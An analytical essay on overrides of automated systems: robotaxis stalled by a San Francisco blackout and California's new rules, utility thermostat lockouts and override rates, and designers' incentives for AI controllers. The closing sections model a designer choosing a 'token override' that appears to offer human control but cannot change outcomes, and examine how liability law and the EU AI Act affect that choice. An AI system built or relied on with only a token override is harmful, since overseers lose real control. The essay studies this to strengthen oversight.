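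The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting doesn't ask again. Suppose N cars each drive for d minutes between requests, and s staff take a minutes per answer. Once the staff are overloaded, each car stands still between drives for an average of

N × a / s − d

minutes. In the example, d is four, because the fifth minute is the one in which the car gets its answer. The 20 staff can reach each car only once every 50 minutes, so it drives for four minutes and stands for 46. At any moment, about 920 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave each car standing for 21 minutes in every 25.

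Reducing the number of requests is therefore at least as important as hiring. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out and that it gets an alert when requests about dark signals surge. A Waymo director told supervisors that cars informed of a regional outage no longer need to send requests about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is probably the most effective fix for another blackout, but it removes the human check, so the city has to rely on the car's own decisions at those junctions. It would also help less after an earthquake, when cars might send requests about rubble or a closed bridge.

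Nobody outside Waymo can put its real figures into the formula. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. But according to the county authority, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars.

The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer a blocked car first, it still can't move. Smith was speculating before Waymo had given its explanation, but he suspects that many companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning these requests. He suggests they treat the cars as parts of one system and work out which to free first.

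### Who can move a stalled car

A remote assistant may be unable to move the car. The assistant supplies information or suggests a path, and Smith raises the possibility that the car will reject every suggestion. A remote driver can move such a car by steering and braking it directly, but this occupies one person for the whole manoeuvre and requires a fast, reliable connection. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that Tesla allows remote driving only after staff have exhausted the other ways to intervene.

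San Francisco's firefighters begin with hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they speak to the company through a microphone and speaker on the outside of the car. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. All this takes a firefighter away from the fire. The manual override can also depend on reaching the same company whose staff are overloaded, so it may not be independent the way a good emergency stop is.

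Dispatchers can call the hotline or send a geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. A geofence is most useful before cars arrive. If a car has already stopped in the street and is waiting for an answer, an instruction to leave doesn't fix the problem that stopped it.

Passengers have much less power. If a car can't proceed, Waymo tells them to stay seated and buckled in, though they may get out if they judge it best. They can reach Waymo's support staff through the app or a screen in the car. Getting out may protect the passenger, but the car still blocks the ambulance. People outside the car have even less power. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, told regulators he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with no driver to speak to. Members of the public reported most of the city's 42 incidents through 311, its non-emergency line, which can't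 move a car either.

### Two cases in Austin

The problem also occurs outside citywide blackouts, as two incidents in Austin, Texas, show. In one, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. Engadget lists this among the incidents that increased public concern. There was no widespread traffic light failure at the time, so a blackout setting in the software wouldn't have helped.

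In the other case, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a driverless car wrong information during an encounter with a school bus. Hiring more staff would shorten the wait for an answer but would not prevent wrong answers. If the ten staff in the normal-day example above were wrong once in 1,000 answers, they would give about 14 wrong answers a day. During a surge, they would also be under pressure to hurry.

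The quality of remote assistance probably varies between companies. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated several and found that they differ in where their remote staff are, what qualifications the staff have and how much connection delay they tolerate. He asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, to investigate.

### The rules since July 2026

California already had a law on some of this when the blackout happened, but it wasn't yet in force. *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) has applied to driverless cars since 1 July 2026. Each company must keep a telephone line for emergency officials. A remote human operator who knows where all the company's cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device, with the same time limit for answering. The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as an official directs, or let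 the official move it.

If a car has an override system that lets someone inside move it, the company must give police and firefighters access and train them to use it. The clause doesn't mention ambulance crews. They count as emergency officials, so they can speak to the operator, but a crew outside a fire department may have to wait for permission before moving the car.

The Act also gives geofencing messages legal force. Within two minutes of receiving one, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the last car to be gone or limit the size of the area. On 20 December, an official with this power could perhaps have named the whole blackout zone at 15:00, two hours before the requests surged, but the cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to get out. A city also has to prepare, because a company has 30 business days to supply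 the information an official needs before sending a first message.

A company must certify that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, voice device and override access before California's Department of Motor Vehicles can renew its permit or approve an expansion of where and when its cars may drive. The certification doesn't cover the geofencing duty, which is in a separate subdivision.

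The DMV's own regulations repeat the 30-second limit and let police cite companies for their cars' moving violations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a backup communications network and a description of what the car does if the connection fails. The company must also explain how a car with a dangerous fault would stop safely, away from the moving lanes where practicable.

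Waiting in a junction hardly seems to meet the spirit of that. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably lose its "level 4" classification, the grade for cars that can deal with their own failures. He would call it level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It promised to meet with developers by the end of the month and said it would keep using its enforcement powers. The letter sets no response time. Axios interpreted it as aimed at Waymo in *Waymo called on the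 carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

### What a later law adds

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1246, most of which applies from 1 July 2028. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Legal 500, 2026), a company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when a car obstructs traffic or an emergency official asks for help. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it. In a fleetwide failure, the company must also tell the local authorities the location and condition of its cars.

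The bill was stricter earlier. According to *No Driver, No Oversight*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Cortese, it would have given emergency crews an on-site contact within ten minutes, whereas the summary of the signed law mentions only immediate dispatch. Senator Cortese's office also described a version that would have required remote assistants to be in the United States. The signed law applies that requirement to remote drivers, so Waymo could apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines.

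The law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If that means only network capacity, a company could comply by having 1,000 open connections and 20 people to answer them.

The table compares the main provisions with the events of 20 December.

| Provision | What happened in the blackout | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1777: answer the hotline within 30 seconds | One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold | Dispatchers would have reached a person, who would have had no deadline for moving the car |
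| AB 1777: direct the fleet away within two minutes | A car blocked Grant Avenue 11 minutes after the first message | Waymo would have had to send the direction by 17:34, which might have diverted a moving car but not freed a waiting one |
| AB 1777: override access and training for police and firefighters | Crews moved at least four cars | More crews would have known how to move one |
| NHTSA's letter | Cars waited for overloaded staff | Little directly, since better recognition of fire engines doesn't shorten a queue |
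| SB 1246: send a technician immediately | Staff were still asking when a field team would arrive 27 minutes after first calling about the ambulance | A technician would have set out sooner, but into the same traffic |
| SB 1246: report the cars' locations | Dispatchers couldn't get through for long periods | The city could have sent ambulances by other streets |
| SB 1246: penalty of up to $10,000 per car for blocking a response for over 30 minutes | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late | The city might have sued over the ambulance, but perhaps not over Grant Avenue |

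The 30-second rule is the easiest to check and would have made a real difference to the dispatchers. But it covers only the wait for an answer, which is just part of the time an override takes. An operator who answers within ten seconds but takes half an hour to free the car has complied with the rule, even though the ambulance was stuck the whole time.

### What the companies object to

Waymo told its regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals correctly, and that it had already made improvements. It has incident managers on duty around the clock. At the March hearing, the company cited an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco, compared with human drivers. It apologised for its poor communication but defended its decision not to pause the service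 immediately, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

If robotaxis prevent many serious crashes, as the company's own figure suggests, a rule that took them off the road at every power cut could also lead to deaths. But average safety on normal days is a poor guide to what happens when the whole fleet fails together. San Francisco replied that companies should have to prepare emergency plans in proportion to the size of their fleets and test them with local agencies. The city has found companies most cooperative when they are waiting for a permit decision.

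When the California DMV was drafting its regulations, commenters complained that the geofencing duties went further than AB 1777, and the DMV agreed and revised the text to match. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the think tank Reason Foundation, criticised the April version of SB 1246 for prescribing methods instead of setting performance standards.

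The staffing numbers partly support that criticism. A law that fixed the number of remote staff might lead a company to hire more people when better software would clear the street sooner. A performance standard could instead require a car to be out of an ambulance's way within, say, two minutes of a request, and let the company decide how. The closest provision in SB 1246 is the penalty after 30 minutes, a very long delay when a patient isn't breathing.

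### Evidence since the rules began

On the evening of 4 July 2026, three days after AB 1777's requirements took effect, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of power in heavy holiday traffic and crews had to tow them away, according to Engadget. Answering the hotline quickly can't move a car with a flat battery, so this was partly a failure to bring the cars back before their batteries ran out.

AB 1777 doesn't require companies to publish how quickly they answer or how long a blocked street stays blocked. SB 1246 will require them to give the DMV records of technicians' response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries by company. Those summaries should allow comparisons between companies, though an average could hide one evening of very slow responses, as it does with drivers' takeover times.

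A disaster that also brings down the mobile network is harder to handle, because the hotline, the geofence, the car's voice device and remote assistance could all fail together. A backup network helps only if the same disaster doesn't disable it. Firefighters would need to be able to open a car and drive it away without the company releasing it, and AB 1777 doesn't explicitly require that. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), thinks regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A city could start by asking a company to cut the connection to 20 parked cars, then timing how long a fire crew takes to move them.

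## Electricity: who pays when customers override a cut in supply

Unlike a firefighter who clears the street for everybody by moving a stalled robotaxi, a customer who overrides a remote cut in their electricity use mostly helps themselves, and other people may pay for it.

Suppose a utility is 20 MW short on a hot afternoon, so it turns down the air conditioning in 20,000 homes and saves 1 kW in each (invented figures). A customer who turns the cooling back up gets a comfortable home and reduces the total saving by only 0.005%. Every customer has the same incentive, and if half of them override the cut, the utility saves only 10 MW. It may then need load shedding, which can cut off power to homes that put up with the heat and homes that never joined the scheme. The utility could avoid this by blocking overrides, but then a customer whom the heat was making ill couldn't turn the cooling back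 up either.

### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, when it was about 90 °F (32 °C) outside, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada, Colorado. The thermostat showed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). He had been able to override similar messages before. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy lost control of their thermostats for hours. Some said on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

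The customers had all joined AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that paid $100 on joining and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, said they had chosen it for the incentives and agreed to give up some control in return. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override. Romine described the effect as "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" and said the programme helped everybody.

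Talarico objected less to the heat than to the lack of warning. He said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat and hadn't signed up to lose that much control. To him, an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. According to Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather*, conservative commentators presented the lockout as a preview of life under green energy policies. Such publicity is a practical problem for a programme that depends on volunteers.

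Both sides could find some support in the programme's wording. techyes' *Xcel locked out customers smart thermostats colorado heatwave*, a republished press report, quotes a warning on Xcel's website that "system emergencies may cause a control event that cannot be overridden". But Google, which offered the programme to owners of its Nest thermostats, still promised them in 2024 that "you will always remain in control". Under Google's programme agreement, users can override a change by turning the thermostat.

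In August 2026 Xcel Energy offered Colorado customers the same $100 and $25, and told them on its enrolment page that they could "opt out of any event, any time". The page mentioned no exception for emergencies, but the detailed terms may still contain one, in which case another lockout would surprise people just as much. Colorado Springs Utilities, a neighbouring company, asks applicants whether they will allow small adjustments on high-demand days "or in the event of a system emergency". This is clearer, although agreeing to an adjustment isn't the same as agreeing not to override it.

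### How often customers override

In field studies, customers have overridden between about an eighth and a third of demand response events. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran et al., 2021) analysed 6,389 thermostats in North America during the summer of 2019. The average event began at around 15:00 and lasted three hours. Customers overrode 12.9% of the time, and the utilities lost a similar share of their expected saving.

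A later study, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, found that ecobee thermostat owners who had donated their data for research overrode 35% of events. The events may have been longer or hotter, so this doesn't necessarily mean that customers have become less patient. An override rate also counts someone who overrides ten minutes before the end the same as someone who does so immediately.

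Most people who override probably do so early. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* used data from 27,764 thermostats to model how people respond to changes in their thermostat setting. On average, people who moved the setting by 2 °F (1.1 °C) did so after about 30 minutes, and those who moved it by 8 °F (4.4 °C) did so after about 15. If a customer overrides half an hour into a three-hour event, the utility loses five-sixths of that customer's saving, which fits what Sarran and colleagues found. Utilities may therefore do better to ask many households for a small change than a few for a large one.

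The override rate also varies with the weather. Sarran and colleagues found that it depended on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, people's previous experience of such events and how often they normally adjusted their thermostats. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 enrolled US households, identifies indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type and past overrides as important factors. An average over a whole summer may therefore understate the rate on the hottest afternoon, when the saving matters most to the network.

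These programmes can still reduce peak electricity use when some customers override them. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* reports a simulation of winter heating in which electricity use at peak times fell by 17% even though occupants overrode about 21% of events.

### Enrolling more households or removing the override

If N households each save k kilowatts and a share p of them override, the utility gets a saving of

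N × k × (1 − p)

To reach a target T, it therefore has to enrol

N = T / (k × (1 − p))

households. The table applies this to the 20 MW shortage, at 1 kW per household. At Xcel's rates, a household that stays for ten years receives $350, or $35 a year. The costs leave out marketing and equipment.

| Share of households that override | Households needed | Extra payments per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | None |
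| 12.9% | About 22,960 | About $104,000 |
| 35% | About 30,770 | About $377,000 |

Divided among the original 20,000 households, the extra payments come to about $5 per household a year at the lower override rate and $19 at the higher one. Removing the override is cheaper only if those households would accept less than that as compensation for losing it.

Some customers would quit if the utility removed the override. If a share q of customers quit, the saving falls to N × k × (1 − q). This is less than the utility saved with the override whenever q is larger than p. At the lower override rate, the utility would save less if it lost one customer in seven.

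Xcel could probably have recruited more customers to the programme. Boston 25 News reports that it has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, so the 22,000 in the programme were only 1.7% of them, though many of the others may have lacked central air conditioning or a suitable thermostat.

The bigger difficulty is that p isn't constant. Suppose the utility enrols 22,960 households because it expects 12.9% to override, and on the hottest day 35% do. Demand then falls by only 14.9 MW, which is 5.1 MW less than the utility needs. If it has to make up the difference by disconnecting homes that use 2 kW each, about 2,500 homes lose power completely because of the overrides, or one home for every two unexpected overrides.

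The utility can prepare for overrides by enrolling enough households to cover the worst day, or by reserving a lockout for emergencies. A lockout once in six years is defensible on these figures, provided customers clearly agreed to it and people at risk from the heat could opt out.

When a local cable or transformer is overloaded, only the homes connected to it can relieve it. Enrolling households elsewhere doesn't help, and there may be no more connected homes to enrol.

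### Britain lets owners override

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require private car chargers in Britain to have default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. The owner can change or remove these hours, unless the charger comes with a demand-response agreement that sets its own hours. In either case, the owner must be able to override demand response. The regulations set no price for an override, but a supplier could presumably withhold a reward.

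By default, each charger also waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. The law firm CMS's *The future is smart* explains that the grid could become unstable if many chargers switched on or off together. If 10,000 chargers of 7 kW all started at 22:00, they would add 70 MW at once. The delay spreads this out to about 7 MW a minute. Owners can cancel the delay, but even if a tenth of them did, they would add only 7 MW at once. The network can therefore tolerate many overrides, as long as most owners keep the default.

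The owner's override has one limit. A charger must not allow an override that could endanger anyone's health or safety.

The government plans to replace these regulations but keep the override. Its draft, the UK government's *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would extend the override to heat pumps, storage heaters, some other electric heating and home batteries from 31 December 2027. It would also make three useful changes:

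- The override would belong to the "end-user" instead of the owner, which should help tenants.
- Cancelling the random delay would last for only one use, so a customer in a hurry one evening wouldn't switch it off for good.
- An appliance would have to reject any command that endangers people or property, including one sent remotely. The 2021 regulations restrict only the customer's commands in this way.

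An appliance can follow the last rule only if it can detect the danger, and a heat pump can't detect that the person in the next room is ill.

In its consultation paper, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the government expected the minor changes for chargers to take effect in the last quarter of 2026. In June 2026, its guidance on smart charge points still described the 2021 rules. Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation* reports that the government also plans to require a licence for companies that control home appliances remotely. The licence conditions could sensibly require clear notice of any lockout.

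### Germany guarantees a minimum instead

Germany gives the network operator more power. Section 14a of its Energy Industry Act allows the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to require households to accept control of certain devices in return for lower network fees (text at gesetze.legal, *§ 14a EnWG*). The regulator's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023) sets the detailed rules for private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW and went into service after 2023.

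When the local network is at risk of overload, the operator must limit the power these devices draw as far as necessary. The owner can't override the limit, but each device can normally still draw at least 4.2 kW. Heat pumps and air conditioning rated above 11 kW can still draw 40% of their rated power.

On a street with 30 chargers of 11 kW each, the operator can cut the total from 330 to 126 kW. If three owners could override the cut, they would add back about 20 kW, which might overload the transformer. A limited charger still delivers 8.4 kWh in two hours, enough for roughly 45 km of driving, so most owners lose little. The cut doesn't affect the rest of the home, including the lights and any medical equipment. The rules don't cover an air conditioner that draws 2 kW unless the home's air conditioners together exceed 4.2 kW.

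Households with an energy management system also get some choice. The operator gives the system a single limit for all n controllable devices, which must usually be at least

4.2 kW + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kW

Here the factor g allows for the devices not all running at full power at the same time. It is 0.8 for two devices, so a home with a charger and a small heat pump keeps at least 7.56 kW. The household can't refuse the cut, but it decides how to divide the remaining power, and on a cold night it could give all of it to the heat pump.

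In return, the operator can't delay or refuse to connect a device because the network is full. It must treat all participating devices in an area without discrimination, restore power in steps to avoid a new overload, and look for ways to reinforce a network that keeps needing limits. It must also keep records that an outside expert can follow, and publish each month, by postcode, how many devices it limited, by how much and for how long. An appeal body would need this information. A separate Bundesnetzagentur decision (2023) requires a flat reduction in network fees for participating owners from January 2024.

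The rules on damage are less favourable to owners. If the operator limits a device correctly and this causes a loss, the owner must protect the operator from claims, including claims by third parties, even though the owner had no power to stop the decision. The operator remains liable for injuries caused by its negligence and for other damage caused by gross negligence.

The rules have no medical exemption. They exempt emergency services' chargers, and heating or cooling that isn't for keeping people comfortable in homes and offices, such as in critical infrastructure. For most people, the guaranteed minimum of 4.2 kW probably makes a medical exemption less necessary, because it can run a lot of cooling.

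There is also no cap on how many hours a day the operator may limit devices when it acts on current measurements. A study for the German consumer federation (vzbv, 2022) had pointed out this gap in the draft. Operators that don't yet have the measurements may limit devices as a precaution, but only for two hours a day, for at most 24 months, and not after 2028.

In October 2025, the network operator Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025) was still describing this control as a stopgap until it could expand the network. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), a German research group, found that practical questions remained, including how operators should send the commands. Germany's rules are more detailed than Britain's, but it is too early to say how well they work.

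In Britain, the network, and therefore everyone who pays for it, bears the risk that too many customers will override a cut. Germany puts that risk on the device's owner but limits how much the owner can lose.

### Rationing, pricing and exemptions

A utility could instead keep the override but limit its use. Field trials of rationed or priced overrides seem to be lacking, so the figures here are only illustrative.

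Suppose each household may override two of a summer's ten events. This caps the average override rate at 20%, but everyone could save an override for the hottest afternoon, when the rate could reach 100%. A ration therefore limits the total cost but not the risk of a blackout. The utility could reduce that risk by counting an override on an emergency day as two.

The price of an override can vary with conditions on the day. An override that takes back 1 kW for three hours uses 3 kWh. On an ordinary afternoon, the utility might replace this for $0.50 per kWh, so the fair price would be $1.50. In an emergency, the utility might get the same 3 kWh by disconnecting another household. If losing supply costs that household $10 per kWh, the price should be $30, which is more than Xcel's annual credit. Xcel's enrolment page ties that credit to staying in the programme and lists no deduction for overrides,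 so Xcel apparently charges nothing for them.

Charging for overrides makes people consider the effect on others, but it also favours people with money. A rich customer may pay $30 without thinking about it, while a poor customer with a heart condition stays in the heat to avoid the charge.

A medical exemption helps that customer more directly and costs little. If 5% of households are exempt, the utility in the earlier example must enrol about 21,050 households instead of 20,000, which adds about $37,000 a year at Xcel's rates. But a register of exempt households misses people who never signed up, as it would in Mushkani's simulated load shedding, and people who fall ill on the afternoon of the cut. The thermostat could let anyone declare a medical need and override the cut immediately, and the utility could check only households that do so repeatedly.

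Utilities could also guarantee air conditioning customers a maximum room temperature. If cooling resumed whenever a room reached 82 °F (28 °C), nobody would have to register or give a reason. This would have helped the Colorado customers who reported 88 °F indoors, if their air conditioners could keep up. But poorly insulated homes would reach the limit first, so the utility would save less power on very hot days.

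For heating and cooling, it is probably best to let customers override cuts for free on ordinary days and to block overrides in a declared emergency, with a temperature limit and a medical exception. For car charging on an overloaded street, Germany's guaranteed minimum looks better, because a few hours of slower charging rarely harms anyone and the operator can't recruit more homes.

A trial could test these judgements by randomly assigning households to a free override, a ration, a price, or a lockout with a temperature limit. About 440 households in each group would usually be enough to distinguish an override rate of 13% from one of 20% in a single event. The trial would have to include very hot days and record room temperatures, refusals to join, and dropouts. Comparing results by income and health would show whether a price mainly stops people from overriding for convenience or also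 stops people who need to. Serious illness is rare, so detecting a difference between groups would take far more households.

Xcel may already have the data for a rough estimate of q, the share of customers who quit when they lose the override. It could publish how many customers left AC Rewards in the months after the lockout, compared with the same months in earlier years. The utility needs to know q before it removes the override again.

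## What designers gain and lose by building an override

The company that designs a controller usually pays for the separate switch, the tested fallback and the drills that make an override work. Much of the harm an override prevents would have fallen on other people, so a company that counts only its own costs will build too few overrides. It may also build a token override, which is documented or shown on a screen but can't change the outcome.

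People injured through a company's gross negligence can be left unable to recover damages from it. In July 1977, Consolidated Edison's gross negligence caused a blackout in New York City that cut off running water in Julius Strauss's apartment building. Strauss, who was 77, fell on the dark, defective basement stairs on his way to get water. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that he couldn't recover damages from the company for the fall. His landlord was the customer for electricity in the common areas, and the court wanted to limit the company's liability.

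### Why a designer might choose a token override

Suppose an AI controller that runs a city's drainage pumps causes $20 million of harm in an average year. A working override costs $4 million a year and halves the harm, while a token one costs $0.1 million and doesn't reduce it. With no override, the designer pays for 30% of the harm, the city for 50% and residents for 20%. With either override, courts blame the city more for not using it, so the designer's share falls to 10% and the city's rises to 70%. These figures are invented.

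| $ million a year | No override | Working override | Token override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Designer's share of the harm | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of the override | 0 | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Designer's total cost** | **6** | **5** | **2.1** |
| City's share of the harm | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Residents' share of the harm | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone's total cost | 20 | 14 | 20.1 |

The designer picks the token override, which costs everyone together $6.1 million a year more than the working one.

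If an override had no effect on anyone's share, the token would just waste $0.1 million. The designer would then build a working override only if

s × r × H > c

where s is its share of the harm, r is the fraction of harm the override prevents, H is the total harm and c is the cost. Here that means s × $10 million has to exceed $4 million, so the designer's share must be above 40%. At 30%, it would spend $4 million to save $3 million.

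When an override does shift blame away from the designer, a working override costs the designer less than a token one only if the designer still bears more than 39% of the liability. Lowering designers' liability just for having an override therefore weakens their reason to make it work. Courts could avoid this by lowering the designer's share only for overrides that had passed a realistic test. A token override would then cost the designer $6.1 million and a working one $5 million, so the designer would choose the working one.

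A small company may pay far less of the damage than a court assigns to it. Suppose the $20 million in expected annual damage comes from a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion flood. A court might hold the designer responsible for 30% of the damage, or $600 million, but a company with $50 million of assets can lose only $50 million. Its expected loss is $0.5 million a year, and halving the chance of a flood would save it only $0.25 million a year.

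### When customers pay for a working override

In the table, a working override leaves the city $7 million a year better off than a token one, and the designer needs only $2.9 million more to prefer building the working one. If the city offers an extra $4 million, both gain, so on these figures the designer would build a working override without any new law.

This deal works only if the city can tell a working override from a token one. If both come with the same stop button and brochure, the city has no reason to pay more for either, and the designer has no reason to build the better one. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970. The deal also depends on the city realising that accepting a token override raises its costs from $10 million to $14 million.

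Neither problem arises when one company designs the controller, runs it and bears most of the harm, as Google largely did with its data-centre cooling.

Damage to its reputation can also raise the designer's share of the cost of harm. If each $1 million of harm costs the designer $300,000 in lost sales, on top of its 10% liability, its effective share is 40% and a working override is narrowly the better choice for it. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for its airline customers. Losses that large give any manufacturer a strong reason to be careful, but the payment came only after years of investigation. A longer wait at a pedestrian crossing or a cold evening in a community centre is unlikely to reduce sales, because few customers will trace it to a company's software.

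### The moral crumple zone

The assumption that an override shifts blame has a basis in real accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

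One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. In both cases, human error became a large part of the public explanation.

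Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to intervene. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

With the drainage pumps, some of the blame the designer avoids may fall on the engineer on duty instead of costing the city money. The city could negotiate the purchase with the designer, but the engineer had no part in it. If the city can also blame her, it has less reason to pay for an override that works.

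The idea has limits. Sometimes the nearest human really is at fault. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, though they also criticised Uber's safety management. Experimental results are also mixed. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports how people judged hypothetical crashes. When only the car or only the driver made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it. When both did, blame shifted away from the car. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) found the opposite in text conversations that went badly, where people blamed the AI that suggested replies and put less blame on the other person.

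An override is most likely to protect its designer when the controller makes a mistake and the person fails to correct it, which is the situation an override creates. But these experiments measured opinions, not court awards, so the 20-point shift in the table is only a guess.

### Fines under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. From then, a company that supplies a high-risk infrastructure system without the human oversight required by Article 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small companies). Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies, including the cities that run many of these systems.

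A fine could change the designer's choice if regulators detected token overrides often enough. In the table, a token override saves the designer $2.9 million a year. With a $15 million fine, regulators would have to detect the token override and impose the full amount about one year in five to cancel that saving.

Regulators may find it hard to tell a working override from a token one, because the EU AI Act lets suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. An authority can investigate further, but it will usually start with the company's documents. A token override is more likely to attract attention after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which the supplier must report within two days of becoming aware of it. A supplier whose override works only on paper is therefore likely to avoid a fine unless something goes wrong. California's SB 1246 bases its robotaxi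 penalty on how long a car blocks an emergency response, so a documented override reduces the penalty only if it gets the car out of the way sooner.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives designers a more direct reason to build an override that works. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

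The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by arguing that somebody else contributed to the damage. Suppose a traffic controller shows green to a car and a pedestrian at once, and the control room doesn't press the stop button in time. An injured pedestrian can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer if the controller was defective. In the model, this rule would stop the designer's share from falling to 10%, at least at first. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the city afterwards, under national law or their contract, so a token override could still save it money.

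A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, which should make Article 14 more useful to victims once it applies. One drawback is that a company that tests its override and records a poor result creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing.

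The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discomfort, such as two hours in a cold hall, or a factory's lost production. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to claim under the old rules.

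### Insurers and buyers

Insurers have sometimes made machinery safer by inspecting it. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer could also inspect overrides and give a discount to companies whose staff pass a drill in using them.

But an insurer that covers only the designer has the same incentives as the designer. In the table, a token override cuts expected claims against the designer from $6 million to $2 million, and a working one cuts them to $1 million, so the designer could get most of a claims-based discount with a token override. If the insurer also covered the city, a working override would cut expected combined claims from $16 million to $8 million, while a token override would not reduce them. The insurer would then have good reason to pay for an inspection.

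Some insurers would rather avoid AI risks than inspect them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These probably don't affect a controller that only calculates valve positions. An exclusion makes the designer pay its share of any damages itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent harm if it has enough money to pay, but leaves victims worse off if it doesn't.

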